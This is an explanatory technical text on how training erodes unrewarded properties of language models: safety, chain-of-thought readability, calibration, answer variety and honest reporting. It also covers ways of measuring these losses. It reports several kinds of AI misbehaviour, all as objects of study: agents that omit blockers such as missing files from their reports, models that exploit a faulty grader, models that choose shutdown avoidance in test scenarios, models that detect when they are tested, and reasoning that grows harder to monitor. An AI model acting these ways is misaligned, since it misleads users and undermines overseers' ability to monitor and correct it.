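Sun and colleagues protect general ability by removing part of each safety update. Their method calculates reference gradients on small sets of general examples (200 on helpfulness and 200 on truthfulness). It then removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along those reference gradients, in either direction. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the reference gradient is (1, 0), training uses (0, 4). A small enough step along (0, 4) improves safety without changing performance on the reference examples. PCGrad, which handles conflicting gradients within one training run, removes this part only when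 the two gradients conflict.

Here are the results for the Qwen model from the tax example, averaged over four safety tests and the six general tests:

| Safety training | Safety score | Alignment tax (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.4% | 3.26 |
| With general data mixed in | 68.4% | 4.94 |
| LoRA | 88.1% | 4.45 |
| Parameters averaged with the original model | 73.6% | 1.47 |
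| Gradient projection | 83.1% | 1.24 |

Projection removed more than half of the tax but lowered safety by 2.3 points. On IFEval alone, the tax fell from 7.03 to 1.30. Mixing in general data did badly, possibly because the 10,000 added conversations came from a public dataset instead of the model's own earlier training. Projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general data.

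On the paper's headline measure, which averages relative changes, projection gains 39.1% and ordinary fine-tuning gains 33.9%. That lead depends on SimpleQA, where the scores were only 3.61% and 0.79%, so the individual tests are a better guide for comparing the two methods.

This experiment protected general ability from safety training. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses a similar idea to protect safety during fine-tuning, by freezing the components of the parameters most relevant to safety and training the rest.

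### Does curvature defeat these defences?

Springer and colleagues object that current defences, including projection, rely on first-order information, meaning the direction of the gradient at one point. An update that looks safe at that point may move the model to another point where the next update is unsafe. In their view, projection gives only temporary protection unless developers keep recalculating which directions are sensitive.

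Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it describes training without projection. In the two-parameter example, a developer who removed the y component from every update would keep y at zero, no matter how curved the loss was. Projection would fail only if the sensitive directions changed during training. Springer and colleagues argue that these directions do change, but didn't test whether this makes a projection method fail.

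The experiments by Sun and colleagues give some indirect evidence. They trained the Qwen model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and varied how often they recalculated the reference gradients:

| Reference gradients | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.33% | 73.50% |
| No projection | 1.57% | 73.43% |
| Calculated once | 1.50% | 74.93% |
| Recalculated every 10 steps | 2.91% | 72.93% |
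| Recalculated every 5 steps | 3.35% | 72.79% |

On SimpleQA, a projection calculated once gave no protection, but one recalculated every five steps prevented the loss completely. This fits the warning that the important directions change. It also suggests that a first-order method can work despite these changes, without calculating curvature, if developers update it often enough. But the MMLU score was highest with the projection that was never updated. Neither test measures safety, and the experiment did not check whether frequent updates would protect refusals during later mathematics training.

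The objection applies less to replay and KL penalties. Both add a corrective gradient that the training program recalculates at every step, so they can respond when training starts to change something they measure. They still miss changes that the replayed data or the penalty's prompts don't cover.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) provides separate evidence that curvature matters. When researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model mostly on mathematics, its loss on general text was about ten times as sharply curved as its loss on other tasks, so small updates could do unusual damage to general text prediction. But in the small image network of Shenfeld and colleagues, the size of the parameter change, weighted by the old task's sensitivity, explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence on the new task was a much better predictor. Springer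 and colleagues' theory relies on a quantity similar to the weighted parameter change, though only for small changes.

### Instilling good behaviour earlier

Developers can also teach good behaviour before post-training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted well. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, including some where it could try to avoid being shut down.

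The model chose the bad action 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% of the time with them. On questions from sources that the researchers had not used to write the documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data helped less, lowering the two rates to 31% and 22%.

The difference remained after both models went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. The latter model's good behaviour also persisted through further training on harmless material. However, the early training did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in other ways too.

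The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%, and scores on two of them, which covered elementary science and physical common sense, fell by 11 points each. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining reduced the average drop to two points and was nearly as effective. After post-training, models trained on the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. Developers can therefore apply the method to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

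Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so some of the differences in ability may be chance. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task. But other work has also found that early training has lasting effects. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that including specialist material in pretraining improved later results, no matter how much general data the researchers replayed during further training.

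## Properties that language models lose when nothing rewards them

Most rewards in language-model training depend on whether the final answer is correct, how long it is, or how much people like it. Such rewards leave out other things developers want from a model: that its written reasoning shows how it reached the answer, that it admits when it doesn't know something, that it can solve a problem in more than one way, and that it reports what went wrong during a task.

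Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a property left out of the reward declines when giving it up raises the score. Unmeasured properties can decline in practice too, as shown by GPT-4o's flattery and the refusals that models lost during mathematics training. The evidence for the four properties covered here is uneven, and for some of them a small change to the reward prevents most of the loss.

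### Readable reasoning

Developers read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, to check how it reached its answer, or they have another model do so. The check is useful only if the text reflects the computation behind the answer. Rewarding only the answer doesn't require this, but current models still reason in ordinary language, and on hard problems the text usually contains the critical steps.

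Earlier experiments disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning less readable. In March 2026, Max Kaufmann and three colleagues proposed a way to predict the outcome before training starts, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. They split the reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final answer, so it shapes the computation that the model has to do. The reasoning reward depends only on the written reasoning, so it shapes the words. Readability then depends on whether the same text can satisfy both:

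| Relation between the rewards | When it holds | Example of a reasoning reward | Predicted effect on readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the computation that the output reward requires | A penalty for mentioning a step that the task requires | Falls |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the computation accurately | A reward for writing in capital letters | None |
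| Aligned | Writing text that scores well leads the model to compute better answers | A reward for logically sound steps | Rises |

In one task, a model had to follow a sequence of coin flips and give the coin's final state. Spelling out each step took more words than a length penalty allowed, so the model used abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty, even though the penalty did not target readability. In an invented example, "t" might stand for "tails" or "turned over".

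Kaufmann and colleagues tested several pairs of rewards on the coin task and on a programming task. Readability collapsed when the rewards were in conflict and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to learn, so some earlier experiments may have found no loss of readability because the pressure was too weak to change the models' habit of reasoning openly.

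The experiments could not properly test the prediction that aligned rewards improve readability. The scheme assumes that a model's reasoning is already readable, which leaves little room for improvement, and the results show only that aligned rewards did not harm readability.

By this test, a length penalty can be harmless. Tracking ten coin flips in plain words takes perhaps a hundred tokens, so a limit of 4,000 would be orthogonal to writing the steps out in full, while a limit of ten would conflict with it. For a competition problem that needs 10,000 tokens of working, even 4,000 might be too few. Developers who want short reasoning could therefore look for how many tokens a complete explanation needs and set the limit above that.

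Released models also show signs of declining readability. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its reasoning was harder to monitor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the next version was even harder to monitor in some tests. Too much changed between these models to attribute the decline to any one reward.

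### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues found that reasoning can become less informative even when no reward applies to it. The scheme of conflicting rewards does not predict this loss, because there is only one reward. They address it by adding a reward for reasoning that is closely tied to the answer.

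They measure the tie by mutual information, which is how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer for someone who already knows the prompt. The training program estimates it for each response as

Î = log π(o | z, x) − log( average over k of π(o | zₖ, x) )

where x is the prompt, o is the answer, z is the reasoning that came before it, and π is the probability the model gives to the answer. The zₖ are the 16 pieces of reasoning that the model wrote for the same prompt.

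Suppose the group has four members instead of 16, and the model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 after that answer's own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, and Î is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10 nats. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 whichever reasoning precedes it, Î is zero, because the choice of reasoning made no difference. The program adjusts the estimate for the length of the answer, caps it and adds it to the task reward, without anyone having to label the reasoning as good or bad.

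In one example, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters was trained on difficult mathematics problems with a faulty scoring program that accepted any negative number as correct. In ordinary training, the model's working on a problem about melting snowballs arrived at 1/2, but its final answer was −50. With the extra reward, both the working and the final answer were 1/2. The correct answer was 1/5, so both responses were wrong, but a reader could trace the second answer to its working.

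Anwar and colleagues report that the extra reward kept reasoning informative across several tasks and made models exploit faulty rewards less. When applied in a separate stage after other training, it also restored readability that had declined, and improved readability in models that had not lost any.

They also proved a limit on how much reading the reasoning can help. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a program solves a problem in general or only passes the visible tests. Compared with seeing only the prompt, reading the reasoning can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and whether the program is general. If I is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. If I is zero, the reasoning doesn't help this reader, however much it reveals about other aspects of the program, such as what its variables will be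 called.

The extra reward is also a proxy, because it measures whether the reasoning predicts the whole answer, when the developers may care about one property of that answer. The reward is calculated from the model's own predictions, so abbreviations that only the model can decode could score as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues expect such abbreviations to matter less in current models, which have little ability to reason in private codes. They also considered whether the reward might lead models to copy the answer into the reasoning, but did not observe this.

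### Admitting ignorance

A score that counts only correct answers always favours guessing over "I don't know". A penalty for wrong answers can change this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer loses c, a guess with probability p of being right has a positive expected score when c is below p/(1 − p). For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, the limit is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Its expected score is 0.2 with no penalty, 0 with a penalty of 0.25, and −0.6 with a penalty of 1.

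*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) recommends that test designers choose how confident a model should be before it answers, state that threshold in the question, and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

OpenAI published an example alongside that paper, with results for two of its models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

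| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives 49 more wrong answers per hundred questions. Any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer reverses the ranking, and at 0.25 GPT-5-thinking-mini leads by 15.5 to 5.3.

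Declining to answer is one part of a broader property called calibration. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 became less calibrated during post-training. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

Much of the lost calibration may be recoverable. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) examined a model trained with human feedback whose probabilities were far too extreme. Dividing the logarithms of those probabilities by 2.5 and rescaling them mostly fixed the problem. Between two options, this correction turns 95% into about 76%. The model still had more confidence in answers that were more likely to be right. The correction doesn't help a user who sees only the written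 answer, because a fabricated fact reads the same with or without it.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures both what models know and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. Its main score does not penalise declining to answer, and Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, says a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as correct ones. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

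The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The leading models differed enormously in autumn 2026, according to two of the firm's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November):

| Model | Hallucination rate |
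|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. In standings from about September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but Artificial Analysis listed it far from the top for knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 led on knowledge, with 67% of questions correct. Its overall score was 43, so it must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer about 9%. That is a hallucination rate of roughly 73%, yet it came within a point of the best overall score because it answered so many questions correctly that few were left to guess on.

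In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so these standings can't be compared directly with later ones. The rates also don't show what each company rewarded. But Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on only 11% of the questions it missed, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first at the time, which is good evidence that a leading model doesn't have to guess.

### Rewarding stated confidence

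Instead of penalising every wrong answer equally, developers can ask the model to state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with the reward

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the confidence that the model states, between 0 and 1. The second term is known as the Brier score.

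A model whose answer has a 20% chance of being right earns −0.6 on average if it states 100% confidence and 0.04 if it states 20%. A model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right, p, which gives an average of p². Because p² rises with p, better answers still earn more. The model cannot do well by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them, since that earns exactly 0.

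Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Compared with training on correctness alone, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on questions that require combining facts from several articles, and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics. Accuracy stayed about the same. The model trained on correctness alone had overstated its confidence because its reward did not depend on confidence.

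The appliance assistant's designers could use the stated confidence to decide when it should say "I don't know". However, this training needs an answer key, and many of the customers' questions don't have one. Calibration on questions with known answers may not carry over to those questions.

### Variety of answers

A model that can solve a problem in several ways is useful to someone who can check many attempts and keep the one that works. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training usually rewards each attempt separately, so it can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k.

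Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 80% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.01%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 16% to 40%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model would almost certainly have solved both before training. After training, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving the second, so the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from nearly 100% to 51%.

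Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers a model gives even when every correct method earns the same reward. The earlier example, in which a model starts by giving one correct answer 40% of the time and another 10%, assumed that training preserves the ratio between them. But in a minimal version of training, with one adjustable number per answer, each small step along the gradient increases the ratio of the more common correct answer to the rarer one. By the time 99% of the answers are correct, the common one makes up 96% and the rarer one 3%. A KL penalty counteracts this, because the best policy under the penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their original ratio, here four to one.

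*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares real models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, and finds the same pattern. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts scored about nine percentage points higher before reinforcement learning than after it.

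In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 declined. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the researchers also listed which of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 each version could solve at all in up to 1,024 attempts:

| Solved by | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both versions | 19 |
| Only the original | 4 |
| Only the trained version | 0 |
| Neither | 7 |

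Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the model loses some of the rarer ones.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives too much credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts, and language models guess better than that. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems at every number of attempts they tried. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how well that model spots errors.

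A different reply is that the earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They used a KL penalty and periodically reset its reference model. On some tasks, the trained model did better than the original at every number of attempts, including on one kind of puzzle that was not in the training data and that the original had never solved. But on some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, success over many attempts still fell.

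The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because training can add abilities where a model starts out weak and also tends to narrow the range where the model is already good. Only four AIME problems were lost, and the original model may have solved some of them by luck.

Developers can reward variety directly by scoring several attempts together. In *Pass@k Training*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) reward a group of attempts if any of them succeeds. With groups of four, a problem that the model solves in 90% of attempts is already solved by 99.99% of groups, so repeating its usual method gains almost nothing. On a problem that it solves in 2% of attempts, doubling that rate raises the group's success rate from 8% to 15%. Training therefore focuses more on problems that the model can barely solve, where trying something unusual is most useful.

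Whether lost variety matters depends on how people use the model. A customer who asks the appliance assistant a question gets one answer, so higher pass@1 helps them. Variety is more useful to someone searching for a proof, who can discard a thousand failed attempts if one works. Losing variety may also hurt the developer later, because a model that always gives the same answer leaves no differences between answers for reinforcement learning to use.

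### Reporting obstacles

Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task with tools such as a file system or a web browser and then write a report. If a file the agent needed was missing, the user needs to know, because the result may rest on a guess about its contents.

In November 2026, OpenAI compared its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

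The agents had become better at staying within their instructions but worse at telling users what had happened. Users depend on those reports to find out about everything else the agents did. A developer who averaged all the alignment tests could easily have missed the decline in reporting.

Mowshowitz doubts that the similar scores on the other tests are reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores could hide a decline. The same doubt applies to the improvements, but the omissions are, if anything, more worrying because they appeared even under test conditions.

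The comparison doesn't establish why the omissions increased, but the cause may be that graders prefer reports of clean success. Suppose a grader who sees only the report gives 0.8 to one that describes a finished task and 0.5 to one that also mentions a missing file. Leaving out the obstacle raises the score by 0.3. If the grader sometimes checks, and gives 0 to any report caught hiding an obstacle, honest reports score higher on average only when the checks catch more than 37.5% of omissions.

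OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, so the models can still report obstacles when told to. But the instructions only help in products that include them. Training could address the problem more directly, because a grader can compare the agent's report with the record of its commands, where a missing file leaves an error message. That makes this kind of honesty much easier to measure than whether a model had grounds for a factual claim.

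## Measuring each objective as pressure rises

Developers can detect losses like these only if they measure the property before training and keep measuring it during training. A single measurement at the end doesn't show when the loss began.

### A measuring procedure

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every objective, including those that no reward measures.
2. Before training starts, choose a test for each objective and write down how large a loss is acceptable.
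3. Run all the tests on the starting model and again at regular intervals, saving a copy of the model each time.
4. Plot each objective separately against optimisation pressure, with the training reward on the same chart.
5. If an objective falls by more than the tolerated loss, go back to the last copy that was within the limit and find out why.

For the appliance assistant, the plan might look like this:

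| Objective | In the reward? | Test | Tolerated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | 1,600 questions with an answer key | 2 points |
| Brevity | Yes | Average length of those answers | 10 words |
| Honesty | No | 1,600 questions about features that the appliances don't have | 3 points |
| Refusing dangerous repairs | No | 1,600 requests, such as how to bypass a safety switch | 2 points |

The honesty test needs no answer key, because the assistant cannot have grounds for describing a steam setting that doesn't exist.

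Suppose the tests then give these invented results:

| KL divergence (nats) | Training reward | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 82% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 85% | 79% |
| 9 | 0.76 | 86% | 72% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 86% | 60% |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes in the first 4 nats, and nearly all of the loss of honesty comes later. The company should keep the copy it saved at 4 nats, which is one point less accurate than the finished model. If it had tested only the finished model, it would have seen accuracy up by 8 points and honesty down by 20, and might have concluded that the gain in accuracy required the loss of honesty.

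### Telling a real drop from noise

Test scores also move by chance. Suppose a smaller honesty test has 400 questions, and the score falls from 80% to 75%. Both versions of the assistant answered the same questions, so the company can ignore every question where the result stayed the same. Say 30 questions went from pass to fail and 10 went from fail to pass. If training had made no difference, each of those 40 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and the two counts would typically differ by about √40, or 6.3. They differ by 20, so

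z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) = 3.2

Chance alone produces a z beyond 2, in either direction, about one time in 20, and a z beyond 3.2 less than one time in 500, so the drop is almost certainly real. If the company had drawn 400 new questions for the second test, the same five-point drop would have given a z of only 1.7, which is inconclusive.

A real drop may still be within the tolerated loss. The true loss here is plausibly anywhere from 2 to 8 points (5 give or take 3), so the company can't tell whether it exceeds the limit of 3. It would be safest to continue only when the whole range is under the limit, but 400 questions are too few for that. Even if the score hadn't moved, with 20 answers going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the range would still extend to a loss of about 3 points. With 1,600 questions and the same proportion of changes, the margin shrinks to about 1.5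 points, which is why the plan above uses the larger number.

A company that tracks ten objectives at ten checkpoints makes a hundred comparisons, and two or three of them will look like real drops even if nothing has changed. Retesting the apparent drops on new questions removes most of these false alarms. The calculation also applies only to this trained model. To find out whether the training method causes the loss, the company has to repeat the training several times from different random starting points.

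Researchers often compare benchmark results without using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% did either.

### How proxy and true reward separate

The best-known measurements of how a proxy and its target change under optimisation pressure come from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxies, with between three million and three billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and recorded the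 gold score as the pressure rose.

The gold score first rose and then fell, and its path fitted two simple formulas. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement fades. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Setting the slope of R to zero shows that it peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

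Here is an example with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. The proxy score for best-of-n is set at 1.25d, since Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly in line with d:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Proxy gain, best-of-n | True gain, best-of-n | True gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
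| 4 | 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 4 | 5.00 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | – | – | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | – | – | 1.39 |

With best-of-n, the true score peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers per question. All of the gain would be lost by 16 nats, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers per question. With reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at about 55 nats in this example, and a long training run can go past that point. In both cases, the proxy score doesn't show that the true score has started to fall.

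Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients mostly to different faults. If the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, optimisation partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high. When the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, each point of proxy gain brings 0.8 points of true gain, which is the ratio of α to the proxy's slope in the table (1 to 1.25). Under their assumptions, this noise slows the rise in true reward but can't make it fall. They think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

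Some of their other findings bear on how to run the measuring procedure:

- Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The divergence is a good horizontal axis for one method, but it can't show which of two methods has applied more pressure.
- Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Testing at equal numbers of steps therefore gives checkpoints evenly spaced in d, like those at 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats above.
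- A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not raise the true reward available at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.
- A larger language model gained less from the same proxy, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

The best-of-n formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers per question. When tested on larger numbers of answers, it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

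The gold model stood in for people, so the curves don't measure any gap between what human raters choose and what they want. A developer who trains on real human judgements has that gap as well as the one the curves measure.

### What later work found

GPT-3 is several generations old, so those coefficients can't reliably show when to stop training a current model. The general shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality, and its typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require an explicit reward model. Correcting the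 training objective for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 set-up with newer and larger models to find out how the safe amount of pressure depends on the amount of preference data, which the earlier work had left unclear. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion.

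In their simplified theory, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain in true reward can then be at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With p = 0.001 (an invented value) and 300,000 comparisons, the data term is log(601), or 6.4. Up to 6.4 nats, more optimisation raises the limit. Beyond that the limit stays at 3.6 standard deviations however hard the developer optimises, while the proxy score can keep going up. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 5%.

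To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true reward it reached. With the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so this result doesn't establish the exact formula, although the advantage of √(log M) was clearer with larger proxies. The pattern also held when they randomly reversed a third of the preference labels.

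Developers with little preference data should therefore stop early, and collecting more data allows only slightly more pressure. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They did not train any language model against their proxies, so their results don't show the point at which a real training run would start to get worse.

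### Hypervolume and its blind spot

Some methods produce a set of models, each with a different compromise between the objectives. Researchers often compare these sets by hypervolume, which is the size of the region that a set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives, the hypervolume is the total area of the rectangles between the reference point and each model's scores, with overlapping parts counted once.

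If three models score (0.9, 0.4), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.9), and the reference point is (0, 0), the first covers an area of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The second adds a strip above it, 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.21, and the third adds 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.08, for a total of 0.65.

Suppose further training replaces them with two models that score (0.98, 0.55) and (0.9, 0.75). These cover 0.98 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.72, so the hypervolume has risen. But the best available score on the second objective has fallen from 0.9 to 0.75. If that objective is honesty, a user who needs the most honest model is worse off, which the hypervolume alone doesn't show.

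Reporting the best and worst score on each objective next to the hypervolume makes the loss visible:

| Set | Hypervolume | Objective 1, worst to best | Objective 2, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.65 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Later | 0.72 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.55 to 0.75 |

The extra columns also show that the later set has a better worst case on both objectives but offers much less choice. Whether that is an improvement depends on who will use the models.

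The ranking also depends on the reference point. If the designers would never accept less than 0.6 on the second objective, they could measure from (0, 0.6) instead. The earlier set then covers 0.15 and the later one 0.135, which reverses the ranking. A developer should therefore choose the reference point before seeing any results and report it with the hypervolume.

### Tests that force a choice

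A model can do well on separate tests of honesty and brevity and still give up honesty whenever the two conflict, because most test questions allow an answer that is both honest and brief. To find out which objective has priority, developers need questions where the model can't fully satisfy both. For example, a customer might ask the appliance assistant for a one-word answer on whether a repair is safe, when the answer depends on which version of the oven they own.

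Two groups built such tests on a large scale in 2025. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues studied model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. They took pairs of values from a large catalogue and had a language model write requests that set one value against the other. They then gave these requests to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each response favoured each value.

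The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Such disagreement was a strong sign of a fault in the specification, either because two of its principles contradicted each other or because it was vague enough to support opposite responses. The models' leanings also differed by company. Anthropic's tended to favour ethical responsibility, for instance, while OpenAI's tended to favour efficiency. When a specification doesn't set the priority between objectives, training still determines it, and the result varies between companies.

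The other test, ConflictScope, comes from *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* by Liu, Ghate and colleagues. Given a list of values, the program writes scenarios in which two of them conflict, then ranks the values by which one the model favors in each pairing. The researchers posed these conflicts both as multiple-choice questions and as open conversations with a simulated user. In the conversations, models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy, so a multiple-choice test can give a misleading picture of what a model will do in use. Writing the desired order of values into the model's instructions improved agreement with that order by 14%, but much of the mismatch remained.

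Forced choices fit well into the measuring procedure. Suppose the appliance assistant's separate scores for honesty and brevity barely change during training, but the share of conflicts in which it gives the longer, honest answer falls from 70% to 45%. Its priorities have shifted, and the loss of honesty will appear wherever customers press it for short answers. These tests don't show which priority is right. Because language models write the scenarios, the mix of conflicts may also be quite different from the mix in real customer conversations.

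### When a test becomes a target

When a company uses its honesty test to choose between checkpoints, it puts selection pressure on that test. Part of the chosen checkpoint's score will be due to luck, as it is when a company chooses among many versions for release.

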